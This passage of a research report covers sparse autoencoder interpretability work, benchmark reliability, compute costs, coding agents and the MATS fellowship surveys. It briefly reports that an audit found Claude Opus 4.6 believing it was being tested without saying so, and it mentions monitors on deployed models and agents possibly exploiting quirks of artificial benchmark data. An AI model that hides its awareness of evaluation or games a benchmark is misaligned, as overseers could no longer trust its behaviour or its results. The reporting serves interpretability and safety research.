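Large dictionaries can also damage features that smaller ones get right, through what researchers call feature absorption. Suppose a model represents a comma as the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for punctuation in general and one for commas. An accurate description needs two active features, but an autoencoder can use only one if it learns a comma feature that points along the sum and keeps the punctuation feature off for commas. This gives an equally good reconstruction with fewer active features. However, anyone using the punctuation feature to find punctuation will miss every comma.

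Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced the problem by training several dictionaries nested inside one another. Their largest experiment used five, containing the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features and then all 65,536. Each dictionary had to reconstruct the activations on its own. The loss was the sum of the five reconstruction errors, plus a small term for dead features.

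In the comma example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the punctuation feature but not the comma feature. If the punctuation feature stays off, this dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2, compared with 1 if the feature is active. A larger dictionary can then use the comma feature to reconstruct the remaining direction, so both features stay usable.

Bussmann and colleagues first tried the design on artificial data with known features, where it recovered nearly all of them. They then used a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 entries had a feature for female words, including "she" and "Lily". In a version with 1,000 entries, that feature no longer responded to "Lily", which now had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 entries kept both the general feature and the specific one.

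The largest gain came on Gemma 2 2B, in a test of features for a word's first letter. With an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one feature per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for BatchTopK) and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

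*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that separate runs will find the same features. Other researchers have extended the released code, as in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which used it to test a rival method on artificial data.

### SAEBench

By 2024 researchers had proposed at least half a dozen kinds of sparse autoencoder, and most had compared them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In *SAEBench* (2025), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues assembled a broader set of tests and ran them on more than 200 autoencoders of seven kinds. Karvonen and Rager led the project, and built and maintained its infrastructure with Bloom, Lin and Tigges.

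| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's description to predict when it is active |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features identify a known concept, such as a profession |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact (Paris's country) but not another (its language) |
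| Feature absorption | How often a general feature fails because a narrower one has taken over |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of hazardous biology but keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting features for gender, for example, stops a biased classifier from relying on it |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's features leaves classifiers for other concepts unharmed |

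Reconstruction accuracy was a poor predictor of the other results. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations less well than BatchTopK, but at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight tests: sparse probing, RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP. With more than 200 active features per token, they were often no better than the alternatives. Their advantage on SCR also disappeared in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly.

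Karvonen, who helped design the tests, was also an author of the Matryoshka paper, whose method won. However, the code is public, and the competing autoencoders were trained on the same data in the same order.

Chanin (2026), another contributor to the benchmark, gave a stronger reason for caution in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He repeated six of the evaluations with different random seeds, tracked their scores during training, and checked some of them on artificial data with 16,384 known features. SCR and TPP failed badly. In several settings their scores fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. On the artificial data, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin recommended that researchers stop using both tests.

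Two of Matryoshka's five wins are therefore weak evidence. Chanin didn't audit the absorption test, which diagnoses one specific fault and showed a very large difference. The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, but even that did not reliably separate minor variants of one design. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports almost equal probing results for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, about 77 per cent accuracy with one feature and 81 per cent with five. Those autoencoders used hundreds of active features per token, a range in which Karvonen and colleagues had found little advantage for Matryoshka.

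### Who did the work

Few of these projects were the work of independent researchers alone:

| Work | Positions of the main contributors | Support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small dictionaries, February 2024 | Bloom, in MATS | Manifund, Lightspeed Grants |
| Composed features, 2024 | Anders and Howard, postdoctoral fellows at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics | US National Science Foundation, Moore Foundation |
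| BatchTopK, December 2024 | Bussmann, independent; Leask, Durham University | AI Safety Support; organized through MATS |
| Canonical units, February 2025 | Bussmann and Pearce, independent; Leask and Al Moubayed, Durham; Bloom and Tigges, Decode Research; Sharkey, Apollo Research | – |
| Matryoshka, March 2025 | Bussmann, Nabeshima and Karvonen, no affiliation given | Lightspeed Grants, AI Safety Support |
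| SAEBench, March 2025 | Karvonen, Rager, Lau and Farrell, independent; Lin, Tigges and Bloom, Decode Research; others at University College London, Anthropic and elsewhere | Open Philanthropy grant, through MATS; computing power from Lambda |

Bloom's dictionaries come closest to the strict definition of grant-funded independent work, since Bloom was living on personal grants and had turned down MATS funding. Noa Nabeshima probably qualifies as well, because the Lightspeed round funded an interpretability study under that surname. Bart Bussmann's case is less clear. AI Safety Support may have been an intermediary for Bussmann's funding, as it had earlier been for Jay Bailey's LTFF stipend. The SAEBench researchers worked in a programme with supervisors and a shared grant, so "independent" seems to mean mainly that they had no employer.

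The composed-features study was academic work but depended on the shared tools. Anders and colleagues learned to train autoencoders partly from the ARENA course and used Bloom's code to set theirs up.

Neel Nanda had a part in all six projects while working at DeepMind. Nanda co-wrote four of the papers and mentored Bloom with Arthur Conmy, and Evan Anders got the idea for the composed-features study from a conversation with Nanda. Without a senior researcher at a company, much of this work might have taken a different direction or not happened.

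### Negative results and the companies' change of direction

Nanda was also on the DeepMind team that published the best-known case against sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 the team reported negative results on practical tasks and said it was giving research on the method lower priority. When it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, simple linear probes trained directly on the model's activations did better than probes that used an autoencoder's features.

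Chanin summarizes similar conclusions that other groups had already reached. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes also outperformed autoencoders when labelled data were scarce or contained errors, and when the test data differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues found that autoencoder features steered a model's behaviour less well than prompting did, and less well than adding the average difference between activations with and without a concept.

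Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that these tasks suit other tools. A probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, whereas an autoencoder can reveal concepts that nobody has thought to label. This is a fair point, but that use is harder to test because nobody has a list of unknown concepts to check the results against. Other researchers tried to improve the autoencoders. Bussmann and colleagues saw absorption as a side effect of the training objective, and their results suggested that other faults might be easier to fix than people thought. Chanin also wanted better designs, but argued that researchers first need benchmarks good enough to show which designs are better.

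Two further findings are harder to answer. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features. In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues reported that baselines with random features matched trained autoencoders on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. This makes automated scores and causal edits, which Cunningham and colleagues relied on in 2023, look like weaker evidence.

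In December 2025, DeepMind's team explained its broader change of plan in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Bilal Chughtai, a co-author, had held two LTFF stipends in 2023.

Anthropic developed an alternative that produces text. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports using the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and finding cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly require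 the descriptions to be true, so the team checked its findings with other methods. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says the company learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders but that their output is still complex.

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities over the year to December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. The company also has to investigate why its models have misbehaved. Explaining the mechanisms completely had proved difficult. Turning internal activity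 into text was working well enough to support monitors on deployed models, but not well enough to be the main defence.

Some researchers have gone back to studying individual neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. Cammarata extends the argument to language models but calls it a working hypothesis.

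In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested language model neurons on practical tasks. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. If results like these hold up, researchers may not need to train a dictionary for many tasks that once seemed to require one.

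Companies haven't completely abandoned sparse autoencoders. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal research notes, three contributors to one of the company's fellowship projects presented a new version and called the method a valuable tool.

### What outlasts the method

Neuronpedia has adapted most easily. In October 2026 Kola Ayonrinde, who co-wrote SAEBench, and Jack Lindsey announced an improved method for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers without a sparse autoencoder. Their note in *Circuits Updates* links to a demonstration on Neuronpedia. The following month the site added pages for GPT-2 Small's individual neurons, the kind of unit it had started with. TransformerLens should also remain useful, because researchers have to read and change activations whichever method they use to interpret them.

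SAELens, BatchTopK and Matryoshka depend much more on people continuing to train dictionaries. There is still some demand. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every autoencoder it trains, and Chanin included both BatchTopK and Matryoshka in the audit. But the gains from these two designs were measured against other sparse autoencoders, so they have little bearing on a team that uses linear probes, neurons or text descriptions instead.

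The critical studies may stay relevant longer than the improvements. Any method that rewards short descriptions can merge features that often occur together, so the composed-features result applies beyond the L1 penalty. Leask and colleagues' finding also matters to anyone hoping to break a model into a definitive list of parts, with or without an autoencoder. Lindsey gave mostly practical reasons for Anthropic's shift, but a complete decomposition was already harder to define if dictionaries of different sizes give different, equally usable answers.

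The early work on superposition is more open to challenge. Hänni and colleagues' proofs about computing with overlapping features are correct regardless of how well sparse autoencoders work. But if Cammarata is right about language models as well as image classifiers, those proofs may describe networks that ordinary training rarely produces. Gurnee and colleagues' results on phrases such as "social security" are evidence against such a broad conclusion, but they come from a single family of models.

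## What compute cost and what it ruled out

Grantees did most of their sparse autoencoder work on GPT-2 Small and the smaller Pythia models, which can run on one rented graphics processor (GPU). Joseph Bloom's progress report on Manifund is one of the few public records of what this cost. Bloom estimated that training one autoencoder on GPT-2 Small took 12 hours at $3 an hour, or $36. Training one for each of the model's 12 layers would therefore cost $432.

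Bloom called this a lower bound because it left out trying different settings, using larger models and analysing the features afterwards. For example, testing every combination of five sparsity penalties and three dictionary sizes in every layer, with three random starting points each to check that the results are stable, would take 540 autoencoders. Training them would cost $19,440 even if large dictionaries took no longer to train than small ones.

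Bloom had budgeted $10,000 a year for compute and now thought this could be two to five times too low. At the upper end, a year of compute would cost $50,000, as much as Bloom's first six months of LTFF support. Bloom described autoencoders as "incredibly computer-hungry" but didn't consider the shortage urgent, because it wasn't yet clear that training many autoencoders would speed up the research much, or that larger models were necessary.

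### Who paid for compute

Stipends rarely came with a separate sum for compute. Zhang and colleagues describe 18 interpretability grants to named individuals up to February 2024, and they mention such a sum only for Yuxiao Li, who received $10,000 for compute on top of a $35,000 stipend. The fund also made a few grants for compute alone to people working on other safety topics. The table below converts these budgets at Bloom's prices, which date from around the start of 2024.

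| Budget | Amount | GPU hours at $3 | GPT-2 Small autoencoders at $36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Clymer, experiments on how models follow instructions | $1,500 | 500 | 41 |
| Felix Binder, one experiment on hidden messages in model output | $2,000 | 667 | 55 |
| Scott Viteri, one year's work on a training method | $10,000 | 3,333 | 277 |
| Yuxiao Li, interpretability | $10,000 | 3,333 | 277 |
| MATS fellow, 12 weeks in summer 2026 | $12,000 | 4,000 | 333 |
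| Bloom's revised estimate for one year | $20,000–$50,000 | 6,667–16,667 | 555–1,388 |

MATS offered each fellow a compute budget of $12,000 for summer 2026, nearly as much as the $15,000 stipend. At that rate, a full year of compute would cost $52,000, slightly more than Bloom's highest estimate. About three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension. Researchers outside the programme would have to raise a similar sum separately.

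Many researchers instead used compute supplied by a company or university. The 2023 sparse autoencoder paper, Wes Gurnee's study of neurons and SAEBench all relied on compute supplied this way. A researcher could therefore have a personal grant and still depend on an organization to run the experiments. Bloom mildly preferred this kind of arrangement, either cluster access or credit that could only be spent on compute, because having a lot of money to spend on compute would be stressful.

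### How budgets shaped the experiments

Each of Cunningham and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour on a single A40 GPU, which is under $3 at Bloom's price. They could easily afford another run on the same small model, but scaling up was much more expensive. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations because they found that training on more data made features look sharper and easier to interpret. They published the features from 90 dictionaries.

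If Bloom's $36 paid for 300 million tokens, the amount used for the dictionaries released in February 2024, the price was 12 cents per million tokens. At that price, one run on 8 billion activations would have cost a grantee $960, and a grantee with Li's $10,000 could have afforded about ten. Anthropic's 90 runs would have cost roughly $86,000, more than two of Logan Smith's six-month stipends. Anthropic probably paid less per token, since its model had only one layer and many of its dictionaries were smaller than Bloom's, and some of its runs may have used less data.

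Anthropic had also trained the language model itself, on 100 billion tokens, which let it study the simplest architecture that still had the problem. Grantees mostly had to choose from models that others had released or train tiny ones, as Hoagy Cunningham did for the earlier replication.

Some comparisons in the 2023 paper were weaker than the team wanted. They hadn't found a version of independent component analysis (ICA), the strongest alternative to the autoencoder, that ran on a GPU, so they used 10 to 50 times less data for it. With more data, ICA might have caught up in more layers, though it would still have missed rare features. A larger compute budget alone wouldn't have fixed this, because someone also had to write a GPU version of ICA.

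The automated scores were based on only 640 tokens per feature. Cunningham and colleagues thought that using random passages alone would be a truer test, but most features would rarely be active in so few passages. When they tried it, the scores fell significantly, although the autoencoder's features still scored highest. They also had to use GPT-3.5 for the predictions instead of the stronger GPT-4 because OpenAI's public interface didn't provide GPT-4's token probabilities.

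Scoring and labelling were expensive at the time. EleutherAI later estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents each. At that rate, labelling all 294,912 features in Bloom's 12 dictionaries would cost about $39,000, nearly as much as a typical six-month stipend. EleutherAI's method reduced the cost for 1.5 million features to $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model whose explanations were somewhat worse. Labelling all of Bloom's features with Llama would cost about $260.

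Other questions needed many cheap runs. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy changed smoothly and no setting stood out as the right one. They saw this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide activations into features, but thought confirming it would take many more experiments. Leask and colleagues later studied a closely related question, mostly with eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small. Eight runs would cost $288 at Bloom's price, though the largest dictionaries probably cost more. So a small budget was enough to produce some of the best evidence against the method.

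Training a second set of autoencoders with a different random seed was also affordable on a model of this size. By Bloom's estimate, it would have cost another $432. Bloom's set had only one autoencoder per layer, so its users couldn't tell which features would reappear in a second run. A second set would have been useful because Paulo and Belrose later found that runs with different seeds had few features in common.

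### Published dictionaries and remote access

A researcher who uses published dictionaries doesn't have to pay to train them. Neel Nanda released some early ones in 2023 with *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, along with the training code and an online notebook for loading them. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a far larger set, with more than 400 dictionaries covering every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. At Bloom's price for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, 400 dictionaries would cost $14,400. The Gemma 2 models are much larger, so the true cost must have been many times higher.

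Users of these dictionaries have to accept the trainer's choice of model, text and dictionary size. They can study what the features do, but testing a new way to train autoencoders, such as BatchTopK, still takes GPU time.

The same applies to circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic that maps how features influence one another and the model's output on a given prompt. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme released code for it in 2025. The method requires a dictionary for every layer, so most users rely on published sets for small open models such as Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic's best-known results with the method came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights it hasn't released.

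Models with open weights have become much more capable. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open models that run on a consumer GPU match the leading models from less than a year earlier. But the largest open models need far more hardware. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model needs at least eleven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $3 an hour per GPU, renting them for a week would cost about $5,500, nearly half of a MATS fellow's compute budget.

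The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US National Science Foundation (NSF) project, lets researchers avoid this cost. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the same Llama model among those whose internal calculations users can read and change remotely. Users install the NNsight software package and sign up for a free key. NDIF also hosts DeepSeek-R1 models and describes everything it hosts as open for public use. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes NDIF as a service for US researchers that is based at Northeastern University and uses a publicly funded computing cluster.

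Remote access works best for experiments that need relatively few prompts, such as changing an activation and seeing how the model's prediction changes. Training a dictionary takes much more data. In Llama 3.1 405B, each layer's residual stream has 16,384 numbers per token, so the activations for 300 million tokens from one layer would take up about 10 terabytes. Few individuals could download that much from a shared service or store it.

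### Models that outsiders can't study

Developers of the strongest models sell access to the output but keep the weights and activations private. Even with a larger grant, an independent researcher couldn't train a sparse autoencoder on one of these models, trace its circuits, or check whether it has the same features as Gemma.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, to test whether the method worked beyond small transformers. Nobody outside the company could have done this without its permission. Two of the paper's authors, Cunningham and Monte MacDiarmid, had earlier received LTFF money. They could study a production model because they had joined Anthropic.

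Results from open models may not settle questions about closed ones. For example, Anthropic needed access to Claude Opus 4.6's activations to find that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. An outsider could look for similar behaviour in an open model, but couldn't check the claim about Claude.

### Coding agents

Coding agents can do much of the programming that used to take up a lone researcher's time, but companies use them on a scale that no stipend could support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the company's median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, a $40,000 stipend for six months would last about 17 days, and a MATS fellow's compute budget would last five. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the highest spending reached $23,000 a day.

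Usage had grown very quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that the median in mid-August was just over $600 a day. The increase is consistent with Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which is based on the same kind of list-price figures.

These figures exaggerate the gap in some ways. List prices are higher than OpenAI's cost of running its own models, and its researchers have less reason to economize than someone spending a stipend. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also points out that running time is a poor measure of the quality of the results. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, but an individual may get most of the benefit from far less running time.

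*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* gives an example from MATS. The author gave Claude a benchmark of artificial data with known features, told it to improve sparse autoencoders, and left it running overnight. The benchmark's F1 score is 1 if an autoencoder detects every feature that is present and no others. By morning Claude had raised the score from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from the author, the score reached 0.97, matching that of classifiers trained on the correct answers. Claude had found a 2010 paper on dictionary learning that the author didn't know, turned its algorithm into an encoder, and combined it with the Matryoshka design.

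The author had a flat-rate subscription and thought Claude used relatively few tokens, because it spent most of its time waiting for programs to finish on the GPU. Claude saved programming time, but the experiments still needed about as much compute.

Bart Bussmann had given several Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier. Bussmann reports that they reached a score of 0.989 by checking whether removing each active feature would make the reconstruction worse. These gains may not carry over to autoencoders trained on a language model. An agent can try far more ideas than a person, so some of its best scores will be due to luck, and others may exploit quirks of the artificial data. To rule this out, a researcher has to test the winning design on new data and real models, which takes more GPU time.

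Agents help most where a researcher lacks time or engineering skill. In 2023 the lack of a GPU version of ICA limited a central comparison, and an agent could probably write one now. Agents are less useful for deciding which experiments are worth running. OpenAI's own researchers criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. A researcher working alone has no team to help catch such mistakes.

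Company researchers value agents highly. OpenAI reported a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If agents are worth that much, independent researchers who can't afford to use them heavily may fall further behind.

Falling prices should help. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. At that rate, work that costs $2,400 today would cost less than $240 in about two years, though companies would probably be using stronger agents by then. OpenAI is also giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models, but people without a university post may not qualify.

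## Mentorship, publication and careers in surveys of trainees

The value of a mentor's help is harder to measure than the price of GPU time. Most of the evidence on how much mentorship helps new researchers comes from MATS, which regularly surveys its own fellows. The surveys cover every kind of AI safety research, but interpretability was a large part of the programme when most of them took place. MATS found that 52 per cent of its fellows' presentations in winter 2023–24 featured interpretability research, and planned to reduce that share.

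### The 2024 alumni survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46 per cent) responded. Of the respondents, 49 per cent were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and 29 per cent, about 21 people, were doing alignment research independently. One respondent was working on making AI more capable. Two more alumni gave that answer in September, too late to be included in the statistics.

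The published results don't show who paid the independent researchers or who chose their topics. Some may have been living on savings or working on a mentor's project, so the share who were independent in the strict sense was probably below 29 per cent.

Among respondents, 72 per cent said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 82 per cent said the same of their peers. Mentors were generally less useful if they had little time for their fellows or little experience of mentoring. A stipend alone provides neither a mentor nor peers. Although 63 per cent of alumni had met a research collaborator through MATS, 46 per cent still wanted more connections of that kind after the programme, and 39 per cent wanted job recommendations.

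Since starting MATS, 68 per cent of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post (45 per cent). MATS reports that 78 per cent thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme. That figure is hard to interpret, because someone who saw only a small chance of this could have answered "possibly". Only 10 per cent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 8 per cent said it had made the quality much higher.

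### Research without a mentor

At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 fellows what they would most likely have been doing otherwise. About 15 (24 per cent) said independent alignment research without a mentor, and eight (13 per cent) said such research with a mentor. Seven of those eight were students, so some may have had an academic supervisor in mind. Another 21 per cent of the fellows said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13 per cent said they would have taken classes.

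Most of the fellows who expected to do independent research expected to do it unsupervised. A grant would have given those 15 people time for research, but nobody would have been obliged to check their work. The MATS cohort rated its mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38 per cent considered it the most valuable part of the programme.

The fellows' estimates of how much they had learned were more modest. On ten-point scales, they thought their breadth of knowledge had improved by 1.93 points on average, their technical depth by 1.53, and their research taste by 1.35. Research taste is judgement about which questions to study, which assumptions to test and when to give up. It matters most to someone who has to choose a topic alone, and about ten weeks with a mentor apparently improved it only a little.

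By the end of the programme, fewer fellows saw a lack of mentorship as an obstacle to their careers, but more saw funding as an obstacle, and over 60 per cent still named their publication record. The programme had thus eased the mentorship problem for a few months, but fellows applying for grants would immediately face the other two.

Mentors' time is scarce. MATS accepted 15 per cent of the 429 applicants for that cohort, and 95 per cent of mentors said that taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that safety organizations still lacked senior researchers who could supervise juniors, which made them extremely selective in hiring. AI automation was making this worse by raising the standard a human researcher had to meet.

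Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, argues that becoming a researcher often takes an apprenticeship, because mentors pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. He also believes that independent research would be a worse option for many of the skilled people MATS rejects. The surveys support part of this argument, since fellows value supervision. But they don't compare the research of people who had a mentor with that of similar people who didn't, and MATS has an interest in the answer.

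### The spring 2024 extension

The 36 fellows in MATS's April to July 2024 extension more closely resembled grant-funded independent researchers. They had to raise their own funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, and about 45 per cent worked remotely.

In its retrospective, MATS reported that mentors were less involved than in the main programme. Research managers, who help fellows plan projects and stay on schedule, made up for some of this. Former fellows advised their successors to prepare for a mentor's absence and to find collaborators early. In one case, nobody introduced new fellows in time to the earlier fellow whose research they were extending. MATS thought an early conversation could have saved them several weeks. Independent researchers without a programme always run the risk of missing such introductions.

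The extra months helped people finish. Fellows said they had only begun to build momentum in the ten weeks of the main programme, and about 75 per cent went on to publish a paper, forum post or codebase. It is less clear how many fellows had work pass peer review, because the retrospective's summary gives the figure as 57 per cent of those who published (43 per cent of the cohort), while its main text gives it as 57 per cent of the whole cohort.

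MATS followed up with 18 of the fellows about five months after the extension. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing a PhD, and three had no job. One had co-founded Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia. Most fellows had hoped to join an existing safety organization or a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join such a company and succeeded. Several were continuing independent research to stay in the field while they looked for a permanent post, and it was probably not their first choice.

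### Has the independent share fallen?

There are good reasons to expect that fewer trainees now become independent researchers. MATS pays for extensions itself, companies have hired more interpretability researchers, and the LTFF has closed. The published figures, however, can't confirm it:

| People covered | Date | Number with data | Doing independent research | Working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
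| First four MATS cohorts | Early to mid-2024 | 72 | 29% | 78%, including independents |
| MATS spring 2024 extension | December 2024 | 18 | 33% | 61% full-time |
| MATS alumni who finished before 2025 | 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 80% |
| Alumni of nine fellowships | After summer 2025 | 647 | Not stated | About 80% |

The 33 per cent for the extension represents six people, all of whom had recently chosen to continue a research project, so it doesn't show a rise from 29 per cent.

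The 80 per cent figure comes from recruitment and fundraising material. MATS, advertising its ninth programme, and Kidd, appealing for donations, applied the figure only to alumni who had finished before 2025. MATS dropped that condition in its advertisement for summer 2026, writing that about 80 per cent of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". None of these statements explains how MATS calculated the figure or whether it includes independent researchers. If it does, the total has hardly changed since 2024, when the employed and independent groups together made up 78 per cent, though the balance between the two groups could have changed a great deal.

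MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people chose to respond. The only published results are in an unsigned analysis, part of a review of fellow selection that MATS (2026) produced in May. They don't include a figure for independent research, and the employment figures are unreliable. The share of respondents in each cohort who worked at a safety organization is between 50 and "80%+" in the text, but 83 to 100 per cent in the accompanying table, which covers 106 people. The table also implies that about 80 per cent worked at leading AI companies, including all 18 people from the newest group, which is very hard to believe so soon after their training.

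The table's column on funding after the programme bears on independence. About 90 per cent of the 20 respondents whose latest MATS phase began between summer 2023 and spring 2024 had received such funding, compared with about 25 per cent of the 63 whose latest phase began in winter 2024–25 or later. The share may have fallen because fellows no longer needed their own grants for an extension. But the later group had also had less time to apply, and the analysis counted a blank answer as no funding.

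When the same survey asked how MATS had helped, respondents most often mentioned research or technical skill (32 mentions), a stronger résumé (30) and professional connections (24). The survey's write-up wrongly says that they mentioned skills less often than connections. A mentor's reference received 21 mentions, which fits the importance LTFF managers placed on references from people they trusted.

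*Where do AI safety fellows go?* provides an outside check using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. It estimates that about 80 per cent were still working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. The author classified people using AI tools and quick personal judgements, and called the result directional. The profiles probably cover a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter suggested that people who had left the field might no longer mention a fellowship that few of their new colleagues would recognize, which would make the estimate too high.

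The author also found that 11 per cent of the people in the dataset had gone on to another fellowship, compared with 7 per cent for MATS. Like a grant, another fellowship can support people between jobs, and a commenter wondered how many take one mainly for the money. If that is common, some of the decline in personal grants may reflect a change in who funds people rather than more people finding permanent work.

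### Who is missing from the figures

More than half of the alumni invited to the 2024 survey didn't answer, about 85 of 157 people judging by MATS's response rate. The true share of independent researchers could be anywhere from 13 per cent, if none of those 85 were independent, to 68 per cent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who are pleased with their careers tend to be more willing to describe them. MATS advises treating its 2025 survey as an upper bound for this reason.

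Even a perfect response rate wouldn't show what effect MATS had. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might well have found a mentor or a job another way. The programme also chooses applicants who already look promising, so their later success partly reflects its selection.

MATS could get much better evidence by following the applicants it narrowly rejected. Among fellows in three recent cohorts, application data explained only between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so candidates just above and just below the cut-off are likely to have been similar. MATS already keeps a record of alumni publications and citations, with 584 entries for its fifth to ninth programmes, according to its *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* It could extend that record to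 rejected applicants without surveying them.

A randomized trial would be even stronger, but MATS would have to turn away some of the applicants its mentors most wanted. Kidd has discussed the idea and questioned how useful it would be to learn the results 6 to 18 months later. A comparison with past rejected applicants would avoid both problems. Kidd agrees that a capable independent team would be preferable to an internal evaluation, though such a team might be hard to hire.

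Even that study, like the existing figures, would leave out people who never applied to a programme, such as those who learned interpretability alone, lived on a grant for six months and then left the field. They probably had worse mentorship than the average fellow, so the surveys probably make the usual path from training to grant look better than it is.

### Forum posts and peer review

Academics have complained about the preference for LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies language models, are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability. They think these trainees don't engage seriously with mainstream academic venues and therefore tend to "reinvent" existing methods.

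David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoid academic venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Others said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy and didn't want to. A mentor could teach someone to write a paper, but it is harder to help people who see no need for outside readers, since they may never find out that another field has solved their problem.

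Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. If he is right, peer review of individual papers would do little to correct it, because the problem is which topics get funded.

Defenders of forum publishing mostly cite its speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, authors can get detailed comments within days. Peer review in computer science can also be poor, because it is unpaid and difficult. Some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT, a practice the machine learning conference ICML has condemned.

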